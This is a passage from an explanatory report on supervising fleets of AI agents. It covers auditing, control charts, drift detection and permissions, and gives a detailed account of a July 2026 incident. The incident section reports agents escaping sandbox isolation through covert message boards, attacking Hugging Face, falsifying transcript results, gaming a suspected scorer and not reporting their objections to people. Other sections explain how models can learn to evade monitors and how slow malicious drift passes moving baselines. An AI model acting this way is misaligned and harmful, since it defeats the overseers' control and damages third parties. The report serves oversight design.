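*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses much more capable defenders. A planner chooses which part of the network to protect, and an executor chooses an action there, such as isolating a computer or setting up a decoy. The paper compares defenders trained for each network with language models that received no special training. The table gives results for the largest network, which has 1,010 computers.

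| Planner | Executor | Steps in which the attacker spread | Steps in which it disrupted its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for this network | Trained for this network | 17.95% | 15.20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trained for this network | 11.75% | 9.25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00% | 0.00% |

The same language model did almost as well on networks of 15 and 100 computers, so it copes well with changes in network size. But the attacker follows a fixed script, from scanning the network to disrupting a server, and the language model's weights are frozen too. The study therefore provides no evidence about an attacker that learns to recognise decoys or to wait until the defender looks elsewhere. Doppalapudi and colleagues leave new attacker strategies to future work. Each configuration also had only 20 runs, all based on one random seed.

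### Opponents from outside training

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, using two simulated turbines. A central controller turns them so that the front one takes less wind from the one behind. An adversary falsifies the sensor readings, within set limits, to reduce the turbines' power output.

Quick and colleagues trained controllers and adversaries together in three ways:

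- In the arms race, each new controller trained only against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against that controller.
- In the population method, each new controller trained against all earlier adversaries and ordinary random noise.
- In self-play, one controller and one adversary learned at the same time.

They then tested the strongest controller and adversary from each method against each other, along with a controller trained only on random noise. Each controller faced adversaries it had not trained with. In its worst case, the arms-race controller still produced 7.9% more power than turbines that didn't coordinate. The controller trained on random noise had a worst-case loss of 39%, and the remaining controller had a worst-case loss of 32%.

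The controller trained on random errors was poorly prepared for deliberate ones. In one test, the adversary made the rear turbine's power reading fall to zero, and the controller responded by turning the turbines so far that real ones would probably have broken.

However, the successful controller was one of a series, and few of the others did well against a wide range of adversaries. Generation 6 did badly with random noise and generation 9 with accurate sensors, because they had forgotten how to handle these easier conditions. The adversaries also consistently beat the controllers they had most recently trained against. A controller that does well against an adversary trained elsewhere may therefore still lose to one trained against it.

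The tests used two turbines and a narrow range of wind conditions. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training with different random seeds would almost certainly change the results. The study is useful mainly as a model for testing fleet supervisors. Each supervisor could be tested first with agents that learned under a different supervisor, then with agents allowed to learn under the one being tested.

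### Letting the auditor learn too

Agarwal and colleagues tested what happens when the supervised model and its auditor both learn. The supervised model, called the solver, writes a program or declines to answer, and the auditor tries to write a test that the program fails. Both started as the same small coding model. They compared fixed rewards with an adaptive system that repeatedly chose among eight sets of rewards based on how well the pair had done.

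At the start, the solver submitted a wrong program in 61.9% of cases. The adaptive system reduced this to 28.6%, whereas two versions with fixed rewards ended at 60.8% and 59.8%. On a separate set of programming problems, the solver trained with adaptive rewards gave wrong answers to 56.8%, compared with 84.0% for one of the fixed-reward versions. But it declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems than that version.

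The adaptive system worked better when it changed the rewards less often and gave the models longer to adjust, which fits Arora and colleagues' case for batches. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the benefit of adapting the rewards from the benefit of choosing better ones. The main comparison included only two fixed reward sets, so one of the others might have done well if kept fixed. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each version only once. Programming is unusually easy to audit because software can run the tests.

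### Which remedies help

Training a supervisor against a varied population of agents should make it less dependent on the habits of any one of them. In the wind-farm results, the population method usually did best when the sensors were accurate, but in the worst case its controller was much weaker than the arms-race controller. Its adversaries may have been less varied than their number suggests, since the same training process produced them all. The population used to train a fleet supervisor should include agents with different models, tools and forms of memory, and designers should hold some of them back for testing. They should also keep earlier versions of the supervisor, because the newest may have lost an important ability that an earlier one had.

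With randomised audits, designers don't need to foresee how agents will violate a rule, but the audits must be able to detect a violation. Agents must also be unable to predict which actions will be audited. If the supervisor audited every fifth action, an agent that noticed the pattern could violate the rule on the other four. The audits would then catch nothing, and the supervisor in the inspection game would lose about 16 per action despite auditing 20% of them.

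A fixed number of audits has a similar weakness. *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on a game in which an inspector has a limited number of visits and the other player can count them. Once the visits run out, the other player can commit a violation without risk of inspection. A supervisor can avoid this by deciding at random, and separately for each action, whether to audit it, though the total number of audits will then vary.

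An overseer can publish its audit rate and still keep the timing of individual audits secret. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) distinguishes a published schedule from a public random policy whose draws stay private. The random policy suits deterrence because agents can learn how likely an audit is but not when it will happen. Actions such as deleting a database still need a check every time, because a single missed violation may be unacceptable.

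There is evidence that training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid triggering it while continuing the behaviour it is meant to detect. To check for this, a developer can keep another monitor out of training and use it only for measurement. If alarms from the training monitor fall by 90% but those from the separate monitor fall by only 20%, much of the apparent improvement may come from the model avoiding detection.

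The separate monitor can lose its value even if it is never used as a training signal. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, this also favours versions whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Using the monitor to block actions can also teach agents what it detects, since they can remember refusals and share them. A monitor that only records stays informative for longer but prevents nothing by itself. An operator could therefore use some monitors to block and others only to record, and investigate when the two groups start to disagree. The two groups should rely on different evidence where possible, so they are less likely to make the same errors.

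## When behaviour drifts: the failure of static defences

Agents also change for reasons unrelated to the supervisor. They learn new facts, collect notes in memory and pick up answers from each other. This gradual change, or drift, can be harmless or harmful. A monitor that compares agents with their behaviour in January may raise constant false alarms by June, but one that keeps updating its baseline may come to classify harmful behaviour as normal.

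### How a control chart works

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process changes. According to IEEE's *Control charts*, Walter Shewhart developed them at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. An operator takes regular measurements while the process is working normally, then calculates their mean and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they usually spread. The chart raises an alarm when a new measurement is more than k standard deviations from the mean.

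Suppose a fleet normally sends 500 emails an hour, with a standard deviation of 20. If k is 3, the chart raises an alarm below 440 or above 560.

NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives 3 as the usual value of k. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a stable process will still go outside these limits 0.27% of the time. A supervisor that checks once an hour would get a false alarm about every 15 days, and one that checks every minute would get about four a day. A larger k reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes.

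The 0.27% figure can be badly wrong for data that isn't normally distributed. In NIST's example of a count that averages 0.8, the chance of exceeding the upper limit is 0.9%, compared with about 0.1% for a normal distribution. Many useful measurements of a fleet, such as blocked actions per hour, are small counts like this. Behaviour can also change without any measurement crossing the limits. If 25 measurements in a row fall above the mean and the next five fall below it, something has probably changed.

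*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) points out that a language model can produce different outputs from the same prompt, so an operator has to measure this ordinary variation before calling a difference drift.

Detecting drift also depends on what is measured. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that consistently approves 73% of credit applications but starts approving them for different reasons. A chart of the approval rate would not show the change. The paper proposes monitoring the agent's written reasoning too, but warns that stable written reasoning doesn't prove that the model's hidden reasoning is unchanged.

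### Fixed and moving baselines

A control chart needs a baseline, and there are two common ways to choose it. A fixed baseline keeps the mean and standard deviation from an initial period. A moving baseline recalculates both from the last w observations.

In the email example, suppose the company gains customers and its agents gradually start sending 600 emails an hour. With a fixed baseline, nearly every hour would now trigger an alarm. With a moving baseline, the limits would rise along with the traffic, so the increase wouldn't trigger an alarm even if the extra 100 emails were leaks.

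### Turning a fleet's answers into one number

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, applied both baselines to groups of agents. Since no single count captures how agents behave, they built a signal from the agents' answers:

1. Every agent answers the same questions at regular intervals.
2. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers.
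3. Software calculates how much the answers differ between every pair of agents and times. It then gives each agent at each time a position on a line, so that the distances along the line match those differences as closely as possible.
4. The software compares the positions of the whole group at different times and places each time on a second line in the same way.

The control chart tracks the group's position on the second line. The method needs only the agents' answers, so a company could use it on closed models. But it shows only that the fleet has changed, so a person still has to find out how it changed and which agents are responsible.

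Charting each agent separately would help locate a change but would also produce more false alarms. With 1,000 agents and limits of three standard deviations, there would be about 2.7 false alarms per check.

### What happened in the simulation

The main simulation used five agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model. The agents had to answer 50 questions. Forty had fixed answers, and the other ten had answers that changed from time to time, as the answer to a question about the weather would. Each agent started with the answers to a fifth of the questions and learned the rest by asking the other agents.

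The agents had to keep learning to stay accurate on the changing questions. When they kept their first answers, their accuracy fell to about 20%, no better than chance. Agents that gave more weight to recent information did much better.

For these learning agents, Helm and colleagues set the fixed limits using rounds 100 to 300. The signal then drifted below the limits and set off repeated false alarms. A moving baseline with a 200-round window avoided most of them.

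They then made one agent harmful from round 400. It increasingly replaced its answers with a meaningless phrase, which other agents could store and repeat. The moving chart clearly detected the change when it took ten rounds, but when it took 800, the chart's limits moved with the signal, which stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy fell sharply and then partly recovered after the fast change, but declined gradually and settled at a lower level after the slow one.

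One run of each kind can't show how often the chart would miss such a change, so the researchers ran three conditions 100 times each: no harmful agent, a change over 100 rounds and a change over 800 rounds. Running a language model hundreds of times would have cost too much, so they replaced it with a simple program that looks up stored answers. The two gave similar results in a comparison.

The slow change triggered fewer alarms than the fast one at every value of k tested (2, 3 and 5). At k = 5, the slow change was almost indistinguishable from having no harmful agent.

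They also simulated up to 100,000 agents with the same kind of program. In one condition, a fleet of 100,000 included 100 harmful agents that changed gradually, and each agent was in contact with about 1,000 others. By the end, 57% of the other agents had the false phrase in memory, yet the moving chart raised fewer alarms than in matching runs without harmful agents. Some of the other comparisons rest on four alarms or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much the alarm rate changes.

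With only 50 questions, a single harmful agent eventually reached every other agent, and in fleets of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. Comparison with clean runs made that increase detectable, but an operator with only one fleet might not notice it.

### Why a moving baseline forgets

Helm and colleagues prove a lemma that explains these results. If the signal jumps to a new level and stays there, the chance of an alarm can exceed the ordinary false-alarm rate only during the first w steps. From then on, the window contains only observations from after the jump, so the chart compares the new level with itself and the chance of an alarm is exactly the false-alarm rate.

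In practice, the alarms may fade much sooner. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the window is 200 steps and the signal jumps by 4. The chart will almost certainly raise an alarm within the first few steps. But each new observation raises the mean and spread of the window, and after about eight steps the average new observation is already inside the limits. It would be a serious mistake for an operator to assume that the problem has ended because the alarms have. The supervisor should keep such an alarm open until someone has investigated it, and leave the suspicious observations out of the baseline in the meantime.

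A slow change may never produce a clear alarm. If the signal rises by 0.005 per step, the mean of the last 200 observations lags about 100 steps behind, so the signal stays only about 0.5 above that mean.

| Steps since the drift began | Distance from the original mean | Distance from the moving mean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5 |

With limits of three standard deviations, the moving chart would raise about 4.5 alarms per 1,000 steps during this drift, compared with 2.7 in a stable fleet. An operator couldn't reliably tell the two rates apart. A fixed chart would raise alarms at almost every step by the end of the drift, but it would do the same if the agents were learning something useful.

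Under the main theorem, which extends this to deliberate harm, enough harmful agents with enough time can move the fleet's signal by any amount up to a certain ceiling while keeping the alarm rate as close as they like to its normal level. Helm and colleagues call this a trade-off between learning and security. A fixed baseline penalises legitimate learning, but updating it lets harmful change through if the change is slow enough.

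### How much the proof establishes

The proof assumes that without harmful agents, observations of the signal are independent and come from the same distribution. A fleet that met this condition would have no natural drift, so it wouldn't need a moving baseline. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that neither real fleets nor their simulation meet the condition, but say the result also holds under weaker conditions, with a more complicated proof. The proof also assumes, rather than derives, how strongly harmful answers affect the signal.

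The case for fixed baselines is also incomplete. The paper states that a fixed chart detects harmful drift, but its proof shows only that a fixed chart raises false alarms after a large legitimate change. All the experiments with harmful agents used the moving chart.

The simulation differs from live monitoring too. The researchers calculated the signal from the whole run at once, so each value depended partly on later observations. A live supervisor would have to choose a reference period and measure later behaviour against it. If an agent was already behaving harmfully in that period, the harmful behaviour would become part of the standard.

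Helm and colleagues go further and conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect harmful drift by every possible adversary. They haven't proved this, and monitors can do both in some narrower settings. Lau and Tay (2019), in *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change*, study how to detect one kind of change while ignoring another. In their example, a machine's vibrations change both when it goes from idle to active, which is harmless, and when a bearing fails. Their procedure ignores the first change and detects the second, and they prove that its detection delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer.

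Their method requires someone to specify beforehand what the vibrations look like in all four combinations of idle or active and healthy or faulty. An engineer may be able to do this for a bearing, but few operators could describe every useful thing a fleet might learn and every way it might go wrong. Unlike a bearing, harmful agents might also imitate a harmless change. The conjecture is therefore most plausible where harmful and legitimate changes produce the same signal, because no analysis of that signal could tell them apart and the supervisor would need other evidence.

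### Using two charts

A supervisor can run a fixed and a moving chart on the same signal and compare them.

| Fixed chart | Moving chart | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No large change in this signal |
| Alarm | Alarm | A large, recent change |
| Alarm | Quiet | A slow change, or a sudden one that the window has absorbed |
| Quiet | Alarm | A sudden return towards the original behaviour |

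The third row is the important one because, although the two charts don't establish whether the change is harmful, they show that a lot has changed since anyone last approved the baseline. A person can then investigate and, if the change is legitimate, reset the fixed chart. In the earlier example, the signal takes 600 steps to drift as far as the fixed limit, or 25 days if each step is an hour. Random variation would trigger some alarms early, so a reviewer would have to examine the drift somewhat more often than that, which is still a reasonable amount of work for one signal.

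### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations. To detect an increase, it calculates:

new total = max(0, old total + observation − mean − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A common allowance is 0.5 standard deviations, which suits detecting a shift of one standard deviation (Bourazas, 2026, *Statistical Process Control*).

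With a fixed mean and a threshold of 5, this chart would probably detect the drift in the example within 150 steps, when the signal had moved by less than 1. But it would detect legitimate drift just as quickly.

With a moving mean, the signal's distance of 0.5 equals the allowance, so on average the total neither grows nor shrinks. Random variation would still push the total over the threshold about once every 40 steps, compared with about once every 900 in a stable fleet. The combination would therefore detect this drift much better than the ordinary moving chart.

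The advantage shrinks when the drift is slower. At 0.001 per step, the signal would be only 0.1 above the moving mean, and alarms would come about once every 400 steps. The signal would still move by 5, but over 5,000 steps. Helm and colleagues likewise conclude that CUSUM still faces the trade-off when it uses a moving baseline, though running it alongside an ordinary chart may reduce the number of harmful changes that both miss.

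### Evidence from outside the signal

Trusted reference tests avoid part of the problem because their correct answers don't change. If an agent starts giving wrong answers to questions such as who wrote the Declaration of Independence, a change in the facts can't be the cause. In the simulation, the honest agents became less accurate during slow harmful change, so regular tests might have revealed a problem that the moving chart missed. But the tests cover only what somebody thought to ask, and an agent that recognises them could answer correctly and behave differently elsewhere.

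The supervisor needs such tests too, because it may judge the agents with a language model that can also change. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses this by regularly giving the judge the same set of old examples, whose human scores also stay fixed. If the judge starts scoring these examples differently, it has changed. If its scores on them stay the same but its scores for the agents fall, the agents have probably got worse.

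When agents' behaviour changes, operators can look for evidence that the change was legitimate. For example, if agents start quoting a new refund limit on Tuesday, a record that the company changed the limit on Monday would explain it. That record has to come from a source the agents can't edit. Operators could also keep a small group of agents that get their information only from trusted sources and have no contact with the rest of the fleet. If both groups change in the same way, the cause is more likely a change in the outside world. If only the main fleet changes, its agents may be learning false information from each other.

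### What a hash can and cannot detect

Rules and permissions also become outdated, because they are usually based on what an agent was like when someone approved it. Kaptein and colleagues propose registering each agent with a hash of its definition, including its prompt and tools. A hash is a short code calculated from a text or file, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code. The policy engine recalculates the hash at the start of each task and rejects the agent if the hash has changed.

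When an organisation changes an agent on purpose, it registers the agent again. The new version gets a new hash, the old hash stops being valid, and the engine repeats its registration checks before the new version starts work.

Hashing an agent's definition detects unauthorised edits to it but not changes that come through memory. The agents in Helm and colleagues' simulation kept the same model and prompt template, and only their stored memories changed, so a hash of their definitions would have been identical in the first round and the last.

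| Change | Does the hash of the definition change? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the prompt | Yes | A record of edits |
| Someone adds a tool | Yes | A record of tool calls |
| The provider updates the model under the same name | No, if the definition contains only the name | Reference tests |
| The agent stores new notes | No | A log of changes to memory |
| Other agents start sending it false information | No | Records of messages |

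The organisation could include memory in the hash, but then the hash would change whenever the agent learned anything, which is an extreme form of the fixed baseline's problem. It would be more practical to log each memory change with its source and repeat the reference tests after a set number of changes. An agent that failed would have to register again, even if nobody had edited its definition.

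Kaptein and colleagues regard drift as an open problem for their own design. If every action stays below the limit for intervention, rules that check one step at a time may never detect a gradual change. They suggest tracking how an agent's violation scores change over many tasks. But this also needs a baseline, and someone has to decide how much change is too much.

### Permissions that expire

An organisation can limit the damage from outdated approvals by making permissions temporary. Tran and colleagues propose giving an agent a narrow set of revocable permissions for each task. In the earlier example of the late parcel, the records agent could have access to one customer's order details until the complaint was settled. If its behaviour changed six months later, it would no longer have that access.

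Without expiry, permissions tend to build up. If an agent gets one new permission a week and nobody removes any, it will have 52 after a year, whereas with a one-week limit it will usually have one. Expiry also makes forgetting to remove a permission less dangerous, because the permission disappears unless someone renews it.

Renewing permissions takes work, though. If every agent in a fleet of 1,000 needed one renewal a week, someone would have to review roughly 143 requests a day, and people who approve that many soon stop reading them carefully. Software could automatically renew low-risk permissions for agents that pass the reference tests and leave the sensitive ones to people. Tran and colleagues note that continuously reassessing agents' roles and permissions improves security but slows the system down, and they leave the right balance to future research.

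### Updating rules safely

A static rule may need updating when agents get new tools or new kinds of work, but a faulty update can do a lot of harm. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, a rule change takes effect for all agents immediately. In the imaginary fleet taking 8.6 million actions a day, a new rule that wrongly blocked 1% of actions would stop about 86,000 a day.

After a trial run without enforcement, the organisation could enforce a new rule on 1% of the fleet, where the same mistake would block about 860 actions a day. If nothing went wrong, it could extend the rule gradually. It should also keep the previous version so it can reverse the change.

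Some rules don't work if they cover only part of a fleet. If the bank in the earlier examples enforced a new information barrier on only a tenth of its agents, deal information could still pass through the rest. The bank should introduce such a rule for one complete group of agents that work together, including all their routes for sharing data. In an emergency, it may have to apply the rule to every agent at once and accept the false alarms.

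### Who can weaken the defence

Anyone who can update a defence can also weaken it. Tran and colleagues therefore keep control of the rules in a separate system that agents can't reach.

A moving baseline partly undoes that separation. The agents can't edit the chart's settings, but their recent behaviour determines its limits, so they can change the defence by acting differently. Retraining a monitor on feedback creates a similar risk. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a monitor that compares prompts with a set of reference examples. Users mark its alerts as correct or false, and the system uses their answers to propose a new set. If users carelessly mark correct alerts as false, the monitor could gradually stop flagging similar prompts.

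The system therefore runs its full evaluation on both the original and the proposed set before adopting an update. This should help, provided the evaluation includes the kinds of harm that matter and the people who supply the feedback can't change it.

Loosening a rule should also require more approval than tightening it. An operator on duty might be allowed to withdraw a permission immediately but need a second person and a test to restore it. Tightening can do harm too, since blocking everything would stop useful work, but that kind of mistake is usually easier to notice.

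An organisation should run each new version of a monitor on the original tests as well as compare it with the previous version. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions, and the organisation accepts any update that keeps at least 99% of the previous version's catch rate. Every update could pass, yet after 20 of them the monitor might catch only 78%. A fixed minimum on the original tests, such as 93%, would stop this decline by the third update. The organisation can add tests as it discovers new kinds of harm, but it should remove old ones only after a separate review.

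## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a test of fleet oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Most information about the overseers' side of the incident comes from three accounts. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* came out. For that study, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 agent transcripts during six days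 at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed questions also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to separate it from the internet and other agents. But all the agents could reach the same internal store of software packages, and some found they could leave messages there.

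Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. This may not be only because the tasks were impossible, since agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the board.

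The agents had already found a way to produce answers that the test would have accepted, but they didn't rely on it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer. The agents still spent days trying to fool one, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

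OpenAI's report describes the motive more simply, as a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers didn't check these classifications in detail.

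### Who could see what, and when

The table combines the three accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages | A team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | Agents have had administrator access to the package store since the day before | An alert leads responders to the board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
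| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic brings down the store | Staff find the compromise, rebuild the store and resume testing | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up new boards | No alert reported | |
| 10 July | Agents post working Hugging Face credentials | No alert reported | |
| 11–12 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack | No alert reported | |
| 13 July | The attack ends | No alert reported | Cuts off the agents' access |
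| 16 July | | | Discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Agents gain more access inside OpenAI | An alert arrives at 12:03, and staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | | Concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face | Confirms matching evidence |
| 21 July | | Discloses its part in the incident | |

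Two weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff judged an early alert not serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI later learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public post. Even the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face.

The two companies attributed the attack by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The companies had been in contact three days earlier, but neither knew then that the other held part of the evidence. Fleets that cross company boundaries are difficult to oversee because evidence is split in this way, and here the split delayed attribution until a week after the attack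 had ended.

### What the records contained

OpenAI had recorded most of what a supervisor would have needed. The store kept the messages, and the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July. But OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, so it missed the discussion in these tests.

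A simple count might have revealed the problem without anyone reading a message. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries when OpenAI copied it. Roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files, and Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so the supervisor doesn't have to estimate a normal level or track how it drifts. The supervisor would still have had to distinguish messages from the entries that agents create when they install a package.

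The transcripts were not completely reliable either. Agents had falsified results in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, though they acknowledge that better forgeries would have been harder to detect. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied, but it may mean a narrower set of logs. A separate recorder outside the agent's reach, like the sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose, would make such disagreements easier to settle.

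### Who judged the signals

People at OpenAI saw the message board before the attack, so the larger failure was in interpreting it. A team observed it in May, and the staff who let the test continue on 27 June also knew about it. Responders investigated again after the outage on 4 July. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance.

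Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The June alert was probably easier to dismiss because it arose during a hacking test. Agents in such a test are supposed to attack something, so a report of suspicious network traffic can look like the test working as intended. A reviewer needed to ask the narrower question of whether the agents were attacking their assigned target, and software could have answered part of it by comparing each connection with a list of permitted targets.

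Hugging Face had less information because it could not read the agents' reasoning during the attack. It had to combine thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new approaches. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that "the successful path was hidden inside the noise" of failed attempts. Hugging Face's later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of them took place on 11 July. At a minute each, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read all 17,600. Hugging Face instead used AI for much of its detection and analysis.

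The outside investigators also depended on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model lied to them but say they might not have noticed if it had.

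### Rules that assumed isolation

OpenAI's main rules controlled each sandbox's network connections, on the assumption that an agent with no direct connection to the internet or another agent was isolated. The package store undermined that assumption because every agent could reach it.

The agents created the first message board without exploiting a security flaw. They wrote to each other using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing software. As in the bank example, each step was permitted on its own. A rule against the exchange would have had to cover the whole group, for instance by forbidding any agent from reading an entry another agent had written. The shared login would have made such a rule harder to apply, because it left the store with no reliable way to tell the agents apart.

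The agents also had written instructions to use only the flaw they had been assigned. They discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it.

After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the paths that agents had misused and rebuilt the store, which erased the old messages. The first runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 on 7 July. By 16:01 the next day, about 19 hours later, agents were leaving messages in the rebuilt store in a new way that the repair had not blocked.

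Training may explain why the agents found a replacement so quickly. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board was in use, and OpenAI thinks this made it more likely to think of using another. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant while the rate of more serious cases rose sharply. A control chart of the overall rate would therefore have missed this rise, and the supervisor would have needed to track severity as well.

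### What could be stopped, and when

The least disruptive chance to intervene was on 27 June, when stopping one test would have caused little more than a delay for OpenAI. Events moved faster after 8 July. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, the share of the board's agents that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within hours. OpenAI reports that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

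Stopping a single ringleader would probably not have been enough. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. But it had taken over from an earlier agent, which passed on its notes, and other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, something closer to a mass shutdown happened by accident when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. The investigators could not establish why. By early that morning, all 11 of the attack's most important coordinators had gone, and activity fell steeply. This suggests that stopping many agents at once can break up a joint effort. However, the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer, so the remaining agents may have been abandoning it anyway.

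On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the tests, and the agents gained further administrator access during that time. Some of these agents ran on a different model and used material that agents from the earlier attack had left in the store. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed that material, much as blocking the faulty schedule in the Airlock experiment did not affect the copies already in use. OpenAI's staff had to disable 311 sections of the store and remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

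They also lacked a complete list of what was running. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

### Refusals that reached nobody

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part at all. It noticed that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, and wrote in its reasoning that it should stay away from them. Others took part within limits. One had a credential that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but kept using other stolen credentials. Another asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request private data, then dropped the idea when a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering.

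Such objections were rare. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. Some of the others may have been busy with their own tasks rather than refusing. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but continued because the task seemed impossible and their peers were already taking part.

As far as the investigators could tell, no agent reported its refusal to a person. They searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting someone, and none tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Others treated the message board as the authority to consult, including one that found an exposed private key and asked the other agents to contain the problem.

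A reporting channel would be easy to add to a fleet supervisor. Even if only three of 1,200 agents had used one, a single report could have revealed the board. But the agents that saw no way to report did not look for one, so agents would need to know about the channel from the start. Someone would also have to read the reports and act on them, since the June alert reached a person but did not stop anything.

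### Whether it could happen again

Blocked agents asked for help through unassigned channels more than once. On 12 May, an agent in training was missing a file and left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Others found such notes the next day and added their own. In July, agents set up two boards within hours of each other, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents.

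These repetitions make it unlikely that the board was a quirk of one test. But most of them involve OpenAI's own agents in similar environments, so they are weak evidence about agents in general. They also reproduce only the start of the incident. The closest earlier parallel to the attack itself was on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated project used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face without permission.

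Investigators selected the transcripts because the agents in them had used the board, so 700 out of 1,200 is the share of board users that attacked, not the rate of misbehaviour among all the agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the attackers would be about 2% of them. Estimating a rate for fleets would also require knowing how many similar tests ran without an incident.

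A controlled experiment could separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of working longer. Researchers could randomly assign similar agents either solvable or impossible tasks, give them all equal time and a harmless shared store, and count how many in each group use the store to communicate.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's August report announces changes in all four layers, some of them still in development.

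| Layer | Change | Evidence in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Monitors read agents' reasoning during training and testing of its most advanced models | Claim that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |
| Reasoning | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes, and a protocol for who decides | None |
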